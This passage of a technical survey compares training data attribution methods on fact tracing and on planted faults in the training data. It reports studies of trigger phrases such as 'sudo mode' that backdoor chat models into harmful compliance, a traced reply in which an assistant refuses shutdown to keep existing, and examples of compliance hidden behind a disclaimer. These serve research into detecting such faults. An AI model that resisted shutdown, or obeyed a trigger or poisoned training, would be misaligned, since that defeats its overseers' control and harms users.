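*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids most of these problems by differentiating through training itself. An example's score is the rate at which the query's final loss would change if the example had slightly more weight throughout training. The method works backwards through training, starting with the gradient of the query's loss at the final parameters. At each step, it restores the network's earlier state and the batch used there, calculates how extra weight on each example in the batch would have affected the final loss, and carries the gradient back through the step. It then adds up each example's contributions to get its score. TracIn also adds up contributions over training, but it ignores how later steps enlarge or undo an earlier change.

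MAGIC also deals differently with random seeds. For any method that predicts a retrained output from the data,

expected squared error = (prediction − average output)² + variance between runs

The data cannot explain the variance, so even a perfect method would have this error. Ilyas and Engstrom remove the variance by fixing the initial parameters and the order of the examples. They can then ask how this particular network would have turned out with different data.

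MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96 for random deletions of 1% of CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, not only their order. Its accuracy declined as the deleted share grew to 20%, because the effects were no longer linear.

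The 0.96 is not directly comparable with TRAK's 0.271 on CIFAR-10, because Park and colleagues deleted half of the data and averaged over seeds. The fixed seed also suits MAGIC better than the other methods, because TRAK estimates an average over networks and EK-FAC estimates the local adjustment. Still, the result shows that the influence function itself can be accurate in deep networks, at least for small random deletions, if the calculation covers all of training.

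To reach this accuracy, MAGIC needs three to five times as much computation per query as training the network, which came to 15 minutes per query on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10. That is faster than TRAK or EK-FAC for a single query, but MAGIC's computation grows in proportion to the number of queries, while theirs hardly grows. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the scores for many queries at once. MAGIC also needs a training procedure in which small changes in weight have smooth effects, and many standard procedures lack this property. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred ordinary training steps beforehand fix this, but the scores then omit whatever the network learned in those steps.

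Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no record of its training run. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) proposes a different standard for this situation, which is to train the finished model further on the full data set, do the same without one example, and compare the results. The run on the full data shows how much further training changes the model by itself, which was the difficulty on ImageNet. The comparison measures how sensitive the finished model is to the example now, which may differ from what the example contributed during the original training. An example that shaped the network early on may have little effect in this test if the network learned the same thing from later examples.

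### Training an embedding to predict removal

Retrieval is fast but ignores the effects of removal, and the most accurate influence estimates are slow. One compromise is to keep the search for neighbours and train the embedding so that the neighbours are influential. AirRep, the method in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025), does this for groups of training examples. An encoder, Enc, turns the query x and each training example zᵢ into vectors, and a second component, Agg, combines the vectors of a group S into one:

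score = Enc(x)ᵀ Agg(Enc(zᵢ) for zᵢ in S)

The encoder is trained on automatically generated data until the scores reflect how the explained model's predictions respond to the data. Agg uses attention, which weights each vector by its context instead of averaging them, so the method can represent joint effects that a sum of separate scores misses.

Researchers have used the same approach for image generators. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, train an embedding to reproduce the results of a slow method based on unlearning, which makes a trained model forget selected images. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) tests such an embedding by deleting the images it selects and generating the query image again. The new images differed visibly from the originals in composition, style or content,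 whereas deleting random images changed the results very little. The embedding was almost as accurate as the slower method it was trained to reproduce, and it needed no gradients.

A learned embedding lacks the derivation behind the influence function. It predicts scores from past measurements, so it can fail on queries or training data unlike those it learned from, and it also learns any errors in the measurements. If the explained model changes, someone may have to measure influence and train the encoder again. The neighbours may also look nothing like the query. If the prosperous gardener affects the baker's refusal, a good encoder should place the two close together, which will puzzle a loan officer who expects to see a similar borrower.

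### Letting the cases make the prediction

A wrapper box changes the model instead of the explanation, so that decisions come directly from training examples. It keeps the network's layers up to the last representation and replaces the output layer with a simple model, such as nearest neighbours or a decision tree. With nearest neighbours, the closest training examples vote on the answer. With a decision tree, the cited cases are the training examples that fall in the same branch as the query.

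Suppose the bank uses the five nearest borrowers, of whom three defaulted and two repaid. The wrapper refuses the baker's loan because of those five records. If the bank deletes one of the defaults, the sixth-nearest borrower joins the vote, and if that borrower repaid, the wrapper approves the loan. The bank doesn't need to retrain anything, and the result doesn't depend on a random seed. The bank can go down the list of borrowers to find the smallest set of records whose removal would reverse the decision. Dodge's objection to similar cases does not apply to such a model.

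Using the wrapper means using a different model. Yadav and Chaudhuri compared the nearest training image's label with the network's prediction for 1,000 test images from each data set. In the last layer, the two agreed for 99.8% of the digits but only 88.1% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, so a wrapper that used one neighbour would have changed the answer for about one photograph in eight. More neighbours or a different simple model might agree more often, and a changed answer is not necessarily wrong. The bank would also have to let the wrapper make its decisions. If the original output layer still decides and the wrapper only supplies the cases, the five borrowers are an ordinary case-based explanation, even when the output layer and the wrapper agree.

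The cited cases also don't show how the network learned its features. All 50,000 loans helped determine which borrowers the network places near the baker. The gardener's default may have moved the café owner into the top five, even though the gardener is not among them. For the same reason, deleting the café owner's record from the wrapper removes its vote but not its effect on the representation. If the bank retrained the network without that record, the baker might have five different neighbours.

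## Tracing what a language model says to its training documents

For most predictions, nobody can tell by reading the training examples which ones a method should return. Statements of fact seem to be an exception. If a language model writes that the Space Needle opened for the 1962 World's Fair, someone can search its training data for documents that state this. This search, called fact tracing, became a common test for influence methods. The test is based on the assumption, which turned out to be only partly right, that a model learns a fact from the documents that state it.

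### Early results with labelled sources

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) named the task and built the first benchmark for it. They took sentences from encyclopedia abstracts already labeled with the facts they expressed, hid one name in each fact, and trained Google's mT5 model to fill it in. Each query asked for one of these facts in different words, and any training sentence that expressed the fact counted as a correct source. They tested only facts that mT5 got wrong before this training and right afterwards.

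The usual score is the mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the first correct source on the list is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second place, 1/3 if it is in third, and so on, and these scores are averaged. BM25 reached 0.776, compared with 0.643 for the best search using mT5's own representations and 0.624 for the best version of TracIn. The comparison favoured the other two methods, because they ranked only a few hundred candidates, which always included every correct source, while BM25 searched the whole collection.

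Akyürek and colleagues suspected that the benchmark favored BM25 for two reasons. Queries and sources shared many words, and mT5 had probably already been trained on many of the facts, since its pretraining data included Wikipedia. Facts that a model has already partly learned produce small gradients, a problem known as saturation. They therefore invented 5,000 entities, each with several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and made up facts about them. On these facts, TracIn scored 1.00, representations 0.996 and BM25 0.877. *FASTTRACK* (2024) also reports that BM25's precision and recall on the real facts dropped sharply when a program paraphrased the queries.

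Park and colleagues questioned the benchmark. They removed abstracts from the training data, retrained a small mT5, and checked which facts it still got right. TRAK had found fewer of the labelled sources than BM25, but removing the abstracts TRAK selected reduced the model's accuracy more than removing the labelled sources did. This may be because some labels are wrong, or because the model combines facts from several documents to answer. They concluded that finding a text that supports a statement is a different task from finding the texts that led the model to make it.

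### A search of 365 million passages

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) evaluated both tasks on a full pretraining corpus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages containing 160 billion word pieces. Each of their 5,415 queries paired a prompt, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", with its correct answer.

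Their influence method, TrackStar, turns each gradient g into a shorter vector and compares the vectors by cosine similarity:

vector for g = R^(−1/2) P (g / √V)

V holds the typical squared size of each gradient entry, which the optimiser already recorded during training. Dividing by its square root keeps a few large entries from dominating. P is a random projection to 65,536 numbers. R approximates the Hessian, and R's inverse square root scales down directions that many gradients share. Chang and colleagues estimated R partly from the queries' own gradients, because otherwise many of the top passages only matched the wording of the prompt template. The stored vectors for C4 took up 87 terabytes.

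A second language model judged whether each passage stated the fact. A manual check found that it was wrong about 13% of the passages it accepted and 11% of those it rejected. The tail-patch test measured influence by training the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The score is the average change over the top ten passages, in percentage points.

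They also ran a smaller search over 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences with labelled facts. Gecko, in the table, is an outside embedding model.

| Method | Wikipedia: reciprocal rank | Wikipedia: tail-patch | C4: reciprocal rank | C4: fact stated in top ten | C4: tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31 | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54 |
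| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90 | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11 |
| Labelled sentences | – | +0.52 | – | – | – |

BM25 and Gecko were much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer about two and a half times as much as BM25's on C4. The last row shows that even the sentences the data set labels as correct sources raised the probability less than TrackStar's choices, so the gap is not merely due to BM25 picking poor statements of the fact.

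TRAK had a reciprocal rank of 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it 300 distracting sentences per query, as in earlier work, but this fell to 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. Gradient length again contributed to the poor results. On C4, the dot product of gradients scored 0.003 and mostly returned long, irrelevant passages, while cosine similarity, which ignores gradient length, scored 0.252.

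### Passages that help without stating the fact

For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact. Another 40% at least partly matched one of the names. The model correctly completed a prompt about where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa", and the top passage was about a different man, the political scientist Alemayehu Mariam. The first name alone makes an Ethiopian city a good guess. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, from which a model could infer that his native language was Dutch.

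Other passages seem to make the model more likely to give a certain answer in general. At least part of the answer appeared in 62% of TrackStar's passages. When the model mistook the French word "Présent" for English, one of the top passages was a web page that repeated "this entry is only available in English". Some results made no sense, such as the top passage for Cadillac's origin in Detroit, which advertised a podcast about comics.

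Saturation probably explains part of the gap too. Once a model is nearly certain that Munich is in Germany, training on another sentence stating this changes the model little. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar retrieved fewer passages stating the fact when the fact was very common, although the corpus contained more such passages.

The influential passages were more useful for understanding mistakes. TrackStar retrieved a passage stating the model's answer for 28.5% of the 1,592 queries that the model got wrong. Many of these answers were reasonable alternatives, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais, whom the data set listed as a comedian. Most of the other passages only partly matched the query, which suggests that the model was guessing from names and associations.

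*Under the Influence* addresses this question by retraining a model without the evidence for the facts being tested. The original was a GPT-2-style model trained on 4.8 billion word pieces of Wikipedia. The filter removed every sentence that mentioned both names in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that mentioned only one if that name was not too common. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. The original model got 261 facts right that the retrained one got wrong.

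The removed sentences, as a group, clearly mattered for those 261 facts. But of the ten sentences that a relative of EK-FAC ranked as most influential for each fact, only 19% mentioned both names, while 66% mentioned one. The influence estimates may have missed the sentences from which the model learned the facts, or the model may have learned much of what it knew from sentences that mentioned one name. Retraining cannot be used to distinguish these explanations, because the filter removed both the sentences that mentioned one name and those that mentioned two.

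### Relevance and effect in a fine-tuned model

A similar split appears when the documents are examples of good answers used for fine-tuning. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the 2.2 million examples used to fine-tune it. They used the model's answers to 1,000 new prompts as queries.

LoRIF is an influence method designed to save storage. A shortened gradient for one of the model's larger layers is a 256 by 688 table, or about 176,000 numbers. LoRIF approximates this table as the product of one column and one row, which together contain 944 numbers. The space saved allows gradients to be shortened less, and Li and colleagues found that this improved the scores more than storing shorter gradients precisely. They compared LoRIF with LoGRA, an older method that stores the shortened gradients in full, and with a search using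 the model's last-layer representations.

Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the relevance of each method's top example from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (nearly the same task). For the tail-patch test, Li and colleagues trained the model for one step on the top eight examples together.

| Method | Judged relevance | Tail-patch (percentage points) | Storage | Time for 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
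| Representation similarity | 2.83 | +0.144 | 17 GiB | 7 seconds |
| LoGRA | 2.49 | +0.546 | 1,639 GiB | 13 minutes |
| LoRIF | 3.04 | +0.986 | 647 GiB | 8 minutes |

Representation similarity found more relevant examples than LoGRA, but the examples LoGRA found raised the probability of the answer almost four times as much. LoRIF outperformed both methods on relevance and effect, so a method can improve one without sacrificing the other. Some of LoGRA's odd results must have come from its coarse gradients. For a question in abstract algebra, LoGRA's top example was a request for Wonder Woman's Amazon password, while LoRIF's was a problem about matrices.

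Li and colleagues also looked for examples that both gradient methods ranked first for many queries and that similarity search missed. In one, a user requests a hateful monologue, presented as fiction, and the assistant voices concern, adds a disclaimer and then complies. This example ranked first for queries on subjects as different as verbal abuse and consumer law. The researchers suggest that the model had learned a general pattern of complying with a disclaimer. The ranking could also reflect a large gradient, since badly fitted examples with large gradients rank first for many unrelated queries, as Barshan and colleagues found with surnames and digits. Retraining without the example, or with its answer replaced by a better one, would help to distinguish these explanations.

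### Why one more step is an imperfect test

The tail-patch test is popular because pretraining a large model again for each query is impractical. But the test is biased toward gradient-based methods. As in TracIn, the effect of one training step depends on the dot product of the training example's gradient and the query's gradient, so gradient-based methods, unlike representation-based ones, predict something very close to what the test measures.

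The bias does not explain everything. If it did, the plain dot product should do best, but on C4 the passages it selected raised the probability by only 0.04 points, compared with 1.95 for those selected by the cosine. Chang and colleagues had reason to expect the dot product to do better, since the cosine divides by vector length, which penalises passages with large effects on everything. They conclude that this division removes noise.

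Retraining provides a more independent check. Li and colleagues computed a retraining-based measure, the linear datamodeling score, for GPT-2 small, an older model with 124 million parameters. The scores were 0.01 for representation similarity, 0.34 for LoRIF and 0.39 for EK-FAC. Among the gradient methods, those with higher tail-patch scores generally had higher retraining scores. Similarity departed most from this trend, but its retraining score was close to zero, so the tail-patch test does not seem to have been biased against it here.

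A larger problem, shared by any test that trains a finished model further, is that the model may already have learned the fact being tested. Suppose a thousand passages state that Munich is in Germany, and the first few hundred raise the model's probability for "Germany" from almost nothing to 95%. One more training step on any of the thousand can add at most 5 percentage points, even if the passage is one of those that produced the original increase.

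The result also depends on the size of the step. Chang and colleagues kept the settings from pretraining, but Li and colleagues adjusted the step size by hand because the original training used far larger batches than they could run. The scores from Li and colleagues are therefore not comparable with those on C4. A higher probability for the right answer also does not mean that the model learned that particular fact. A page that repeats "English" may make that answer more likely for every question about a language. Measuring the change on related queries with different answers would show whether this had happened.

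### What word matching misses

The strongest reason to compute influence is that it can connect texts with almost no words in common. Grosse and colleagues looked for the pretraining texts that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and says it would like to continue existing and learning. In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts all shared short phrases with the reply but had little connection to its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which were used to "existing" without a bishop, and another was about an Israeli government with no right to "continue existing".

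In a model with 52 billion parameters, the text that most influenced the reply was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which the computer Hal is sorry to see its human crew leave. Another influential text described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Both texts share the reply's theme of wanting to go on living but few of its words, so BM25 would be unlikely to rank them highly. Grosse and colleagues saw the same shift towards more abstract matches in programming, mathematics and text in other languages. However, they could search only part of the pretraining data, and they used models that had not yet been fine-tuned into assistants.

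They were also surprised to find that a text had a substantial influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before the phrases related to the completion. If the prompt is "The capital of France is", a text that mentions France and then Paris should help, while one that mentions Paris and then France should have almost no effect, because it mainly trains the model to produce "France" after "Paris". BM25 ignores word order and would score the two texts the same. The effect of word order may be another reason documents that state a fact can do little to raise its probability.

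Later work partly supports the finding about scale. Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and found that TrackStar's top passages contained the fact more often as the models grew and as training went on, which they take as a sign that better models rely more on text that actually states a fact. But *Under the Influence* cites a study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which a document supporting the fact was among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases.

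*Under the Influence* also tested grammar, where the useful similarity is structural. Its models were trained on up to 5.6 billion word pieces, then retrained without sentences containing a construction to check that they had learned it from those sentences. Up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained the construction in "there are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself". Many of the remaining sentences were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee", where a pronoun also has to match "the boy". BM25 found the reflexives every time because they contain words like "himself". It matched the best influence method on one of the other three constructions and did worse on two. Influence is therefore most useful when no particular word identifies what the model has learned.

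### Searching the full training data

Computing influence over trillions of words is still infeasible, so the tools people can use today rely on retrieval. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public system that compares a response from an OLMo model with the model's entire training data, 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion word pieces. The system highlights passages of the response that appear word for word in the data and shows the documents that contain them.

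The system is fast because it stores a list of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. It can then find a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary, and halving the search range about 40 times is enough for trillions of entries. For each starting point in the response, the program finds the longest match, drops matches that lie inside longer ones, and keeps the longest and most unusual, about one for every 20 word pieces. It fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by BM25 score. Tracing a typical response of 458 word pieces took 4.5 seconds.

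A user can read a web page that matches a claim about the Space Needle, or discover that a striking phrase in a story also appears in fan fiction. Liu and colleagues warn, however, that the matched documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the response, or as evidence that it is true.

Renaming variables can also make exact matching fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven word pieces, which rarely contained a renamed variable. In fragments of more than 15, the new names split the code into short, common sequences that occur in many files, so the true source no longer ranked first. A method that compares sets of small fingerprints scored 30 to 45 points higher on reciprocal rank.

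In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) focused on tracing answers to disguised questions. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that do not exist, and trained nine open models further on these articles. They then asked the models short questions, either directly or disguised by replacing key words, setting the question in a role-play, surrounding it with irrelevant text, or phrasing it indirectly. A method had to find the article each answer came from. To detect methods that match only the subject, the collection included altered articles with the same topic and style but without the facts needed for the answer.

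The best of eleven standard retrieval methods put a correct article in its top ten for 37.3% of answers. Adding a comparison of the answer's words with the model's internal state as it processed each article raised this to 42.3%. A ranker trained on answers with known sources did best, reaching 52.2% on articles it had not seen in training. It still missed the source for almost half of the answers, even though the facts were invented and the collection was small.

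Because the facts are invented, the models must have learned them from these articles. This evidence comes closer to supporting a causal claim than most retrieval tests do. But each article also had paraphrases, and the test counts any of them as correct without measuring which ones the model needed. The researchers describe influence as a complementary question about training, and they compare only retrieval methods.

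Some developers now build the search into the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters whose output layer uses a library of more than 33,000 understandable concepts. Its score for each word is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and from an unlabeled part. A user can trace a group of words to the concepts behind it, retrieve training data, and strengthen or weaken a concept to change the output without retraining.

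The paper describes the retrieved documents as "similar training data", which is the safest way to interpret them. Turning down a concept and watching the output change directly tests that concept's role, but not the role of the documents, since a model could have learned the same concept from thousands of other documents.

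## Finding planted causes

Researchers who train a model on invented facts know which documents it learned them from. Researchers can also plant a fault in the training data, train a network on that data, and check which explanation method finds the faulty examples. The fault may be a batch of wrong labels, a shortcut such as a watermark that appears only on photographs of dogs, a trigger phrase that switches on a behaviour, or a set of harmful answers.

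The network must have learned the fault, which the researcher can check by training another network without the planted examples. Even then, the researcher knows only that the planted examples caused the fault as a group. Most of these tests count every planted example as equally correct, so they measure whether a method can pick out the group, but not whether it ranks the examples by their effect.

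### Wrong labels

Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 emails and trained a logistic regression to recognise spam from the words in each email. They simulated a person who checks the emails one at a time and corrects any flipped label. They ordered the emails by each one's influence on its own loss, gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ / n. This self-influence estimates how much the model's loss on an email would rise if that email were left out of the training data. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence first repaired the data faster than checking at random or starting with the highest training loss.

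Self-influence may have outperformed the loss because it also depends on how unusual an email's words are. In logistic regression, self-influence is proportional to the squared residual multiplied by xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ, where xᵢ is the email's word vector, while the loss depends only on the residual. The second factor works like leverage in a linear fit and is large for emails with unusual words. The model may fit these emails fairly well even when their labels are wrong, so their loss stays modest.

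A similarity search ignores labels, but a person could compare each email's label with those of its nearest neighbours and recheck any "legitimate" email surrounded by spam. Koh and Liang did not try this. It should work for random flips, because most of the neighbours have correct labels. It would fail if a clerk had marked every loan to a café as a default, because the neighbours would all have the same wrong label. Self-influence would also be less effective at finding these errors, because a network can fit a consistent error well and leave only small residuals.

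### Shortcuts

*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, an early study of shortcuts in text classifiers, looked for a shortcut that nobody had planted. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and BERT models were known to answer "yes" too often when the second sentence reuses the words of the first. The test pairs came from a diagnostic collection in which the second sentence always reuses the first sentence's words but follows from it only half the time.

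One test pair was "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager". The most influential training pairs, such as "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price", were not about managers. But in the pairs at both ends of the ranking, supporting and opposing, the two texts shared many words.

To measure this, the study plotted word overlap against influence for every training pair and fitted a parabola. A large positive quadratic coefficient means overlap is high at both ends of the ranking. The coefficient averaged 0.0033 for the diagnostic pairs, whether BERT had answered "yes" or "no", and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary pairs. If training pairs with high overlap simply had large gradients, the coefficient should have been high for the ordinary pairs too.

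The pattern also changed with the query. When the researchers added a "not" to the second sentence, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, and the coefficient for negation words rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. They still consider such a pattern necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used the shortcut.

A list of neighbours can show a shortcut only if the representation encodes it. Suppose one branch of the bank recorded its defaults but lost most of its repaid loans, and the network learned to refuse applicants from that branch. A separate embedding of borrowers' trades and incomes would match the baker with café owners from every branch. The network's last layer must contain some information about the branch, because the readout relies on it. But that layer may combine the branch code and high debts into a single measure of risk. The baker's neighbours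 would then include indebted borrowers from other branches, and the list would show no obvious pattern.

A search of a network's hidden representations might detect an altered training image that a search of the pixels would miss. Koh and Liang altered training images imperceptibly to make a classifier of dogs and fish fail on chosen test images. Only the classifier's last layer was trained, on 1,800 images, and altering one training image was enough to flip the prediction on 335 of the 591 test images it had classified correctly. In pixels, an altered image moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. In the last hidden layer, it moved by about as much as that average distance.

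A list can also be too short to reveal a shortcut. Suppose 8% of all loans come from the faulty branch, but 20% of those near the top of the baker's list do. The top ten would contain two such loans on average, but ten loans picked at random would contain at least two about 19% of the time. The top 500 would contain about 100, compared with about 40 in a random 500, and a difference that large would almost never occur by chance. However, the user has to suspect the branch code first to know which feature to count.

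### Harmful answers and trigger phrases

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, compared similarity and influence on the same planted data. They fine-tuned two chat models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, on several datasets. One contained 20 harmful requests with compliant answers among harmless examples. Others contained examples of five emotions, ten ways of transforming a sentence or ten kinds of arithmetic problem. In the last group, ending a harmful request with a phrase such as "sudo mode" made the model comply.

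The harmful examples caused Llama 2 to comply with harmful requests. It complied with 90% of new harmful requests after training on the mixture, and with less than 1% after training on the harmless examples alone.

The table shows, for Llama 2, how often the top-ranked training example was of the same planted kind as the query. The influence column gives the best result from three methods: the gradient dot product, LiSSA, and a faster approximation called DataInf. The similarity search used the last layer's representation of the last word piece.

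| Planted data | Influence | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful examples among 40 | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| 20 harmful examples among 250 | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Five emotions | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Ten sentence transformations | 39.0% | 100% |
| Ten kinds of arithmetic problem | 99.0% | 100% |
| One trigger phrase | 73.0% | 100% |
| Five trigger phrases | 42.6% | 100% |

With 20 harmful examples among 250, a random choice would be right 8% of the time, so influence was no better than chance at ranking a harmful example first. Similarity almost always ranked one first but was worse at finding the rest. Its top 20 contained about half of the harmful examples for Llama 2 and only about three of the 20 for Mistral, so someone using it to clean the data would have missed many of them.

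Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failure of influence functions. One is that when the Hessian has curvature in only a few directions, damping makes its inverse close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the score reduces to a gradient dot product. In their results, LiSSA and the plain dot product were almost identical. But they ran LiSSA for only ten rounds, whereas Koh and Liang used 5,000 for a small digit classifier. Stopping that early could by itself keep the estimate close to the plain gradient.

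The second reason is that nobody can tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the accuracy of the gradient scores varied between checkpoints. The third is that changes in parameters do not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful and on harmless examples moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, although only the harmful examples made the model comply. This argument is weaker than it looks because an influence score also depends on the direction of the shift, and two shifts of equal length can have very different effects on a query.

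### Clues in the wording

The task may also have been easy for similarity search. When a query asked for step-by-step instructions for insider trading, the nearest neighbour was a request for step-by-step instructions for stealing someone's identity, and both answers began with a numbered step about determining something. Arithmetic problems of the same kind differed only in names and numbers. Each trigger phrase came with its own opening, such as "Sure daddy!", so a search could match the triggers or the openings without any information about what the model had learned. The emotion examples had no such template, and similarity found fewer of the matching ones, although it still did much better than influence.

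In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this directly by adding examples that resemble the planted ones. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations and trained several models on the mixture. In a harder version, the harmless data also included safe refusals of harmful requests, which a method that matches subject or style will confuse with the unsafe examples.

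The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve. A method scores 1 if it ranks every unsafe example above every harmless one, and a random order would score below 0.01. EK-FAC required too much computation to run on the larger model.

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | With refusals added | Llama 3.1 8B | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.989 | 0.585 |
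| Gradient cosine | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | – | – |

Similarity lost the most accuracy on the larger model, which suggests that much of its near-perfect score came from subject and style. But the gradient methods lost accuracy too, and similarity remained more accurate. The cosine also did much better than the dot product, so Li and colleagues probably understated the accuracy of influence by including the gradients' lengths in the score.

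WildGuard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, did best on the harder test. It scored 0.827 without the refusals and 0.817 with them. It recognises harmful answers by reading them, without examining the trained models. A method can therefore score well by recognising harmful text, so a good score is only indirect evidence about what caused a model's behaviour. Jiao and colleagues also retrained without the 30 examples that a gradient method had ranked highest, which made the models safer.

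Simple methods also matched attribution in their tests of choosing training data. After an early stage of pretraining, a model with a billion parameters averaged 46.7% on seven benchmarks when it continued training on random text. It averaged 47.5% with text selected by BM25, 47.6% with gradient cosine and 47.7% with a classifier that rates educational value. Gradient cosine took about ten times as much computation as the other methods in this comparison. Its advantage over similarity was clearer in fact tracing on the smaller models, where Jiao and colleagues had replaced names in the evidence to reduce word overlap.

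### Influence on a trait

Any single query contains details unrelated to the behaviour of interest. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) examined a model's answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. They grouped the training examples by subject using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits representations into features people can often name. The groups that most influenced the answer concerned legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

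They therefore computed influence on a concept direction instead of on the answer. For a malice direction, the most influential groups concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The same problem occurs with pictures. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025) found in *Concept-TRAK* that, for a pencil drawing of the cartoon character Pikachu, TRAK returned other pencil drawings, while a version aimed at the character returned pictures of Pikachu.

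One way to get a direction for malice is to fit a linear classifier that separates the representations of malicious and harmless answers at a chosen layer. The classifier's weights are the direction v, and an answer with representation a has the trait score vᵀa.

### From influence to projection

Concept Influence estimates how much vᵀa for the query would change if a training example were given extra weight. Let J be the Jacobian of a, which contains the rate of change of each entry of a with respect to each parameter. The gradient of vᵀa is then Jᵀv. For training example i, let Jᵢ be the corresponding Jacobian and uᵢ the gradient of the loss with respect to the example's representation. By the chain rule, the example's loss gradient is gᵢ = Jᵢᵀuᵢ for the parameters up to the chosen layer. Later parameters cannot affect vᵀa directly, and they drop out of the calculation completely once we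 ignore the Hessian.

Extra weight on the example shifts the parameters in the direction −H⁻¹gᵢ, so its influence on the trait is

−vᵀJH⁻¹Jᵢᵀuᵢ

A positive value means that the example strengthens the trait. Kowal and colleagues simplify this in four steps:

- Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which gives −vᵀJJᵢᵀuᵢ, a form of gradient similarity.
- Replace JJᵢᵀ with the identity matrix as well, which gives −vᵀuᵢ.
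- Replace −uᵢ with aᵢ − aᵢ′, where aᵢ is the representation of the training answer and aᵢ′ that of the answer the model would give by itself. The result, vᵀ(aᵢ − aᵢ′), is the projection difference.
- Leave out the model's own answer, so that only the projection vᵀaᵢ remains.

The matrix JJᵢᵀ describes how a training step on example i moves the query's representation. Replacing it with the identity matrix assumes that whatever the model learns from the example carries over unchanged to the query. It also removes the query from the formula, so the score describes a trait in general and no longer explains a particular prediction.

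The third step substitutes the difference between the two answers for −uᵢ. This substitution isn't calculated, but it is plausible because −uᵢ points in the direction the representation would have to move to fit the training answer better, and the difference between the answers should point roughly the same way. The derivation shows how the scores are related but doesn't bound the error of the final score. Searching with that score works like dot-product retrieval, with a concept direction in place of the query.

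The simplification makes plain projection about 20 times as fast as either influence method. For 1,000 training examples, plain projection took 57 seconds and projection difference 142, compared with 1,161 for ordinary influence and 1,170 for Concept Influence. Projection difference takes longer than plain projection because the model has to write its own answer to every training prompt.

### Filtering and retraining

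Kowal and colleagues tested the four scores on data that cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general. The four datasets covered biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Half the examples in each were harmful and half harmless, and both halves included answers to the same kinds of prompt, so an example's subject was a poorer clue to whether it was harmful than in the mixtures Li and colleagues used.

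Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each collection, and a language model rated its answers for malice from 0 to 100. They then ranked the examples by each score and retrained the model without the highest-ranked ones, or on those alone. Filtering with any of the scores substantially reduced malice, and Concept Influence did best on all four collections. For insecure code, the malice rating was about 1 after training on the full collection and about 10 after training on a selected subset, evidently because the harmless half of the full collection had weakened the effect.

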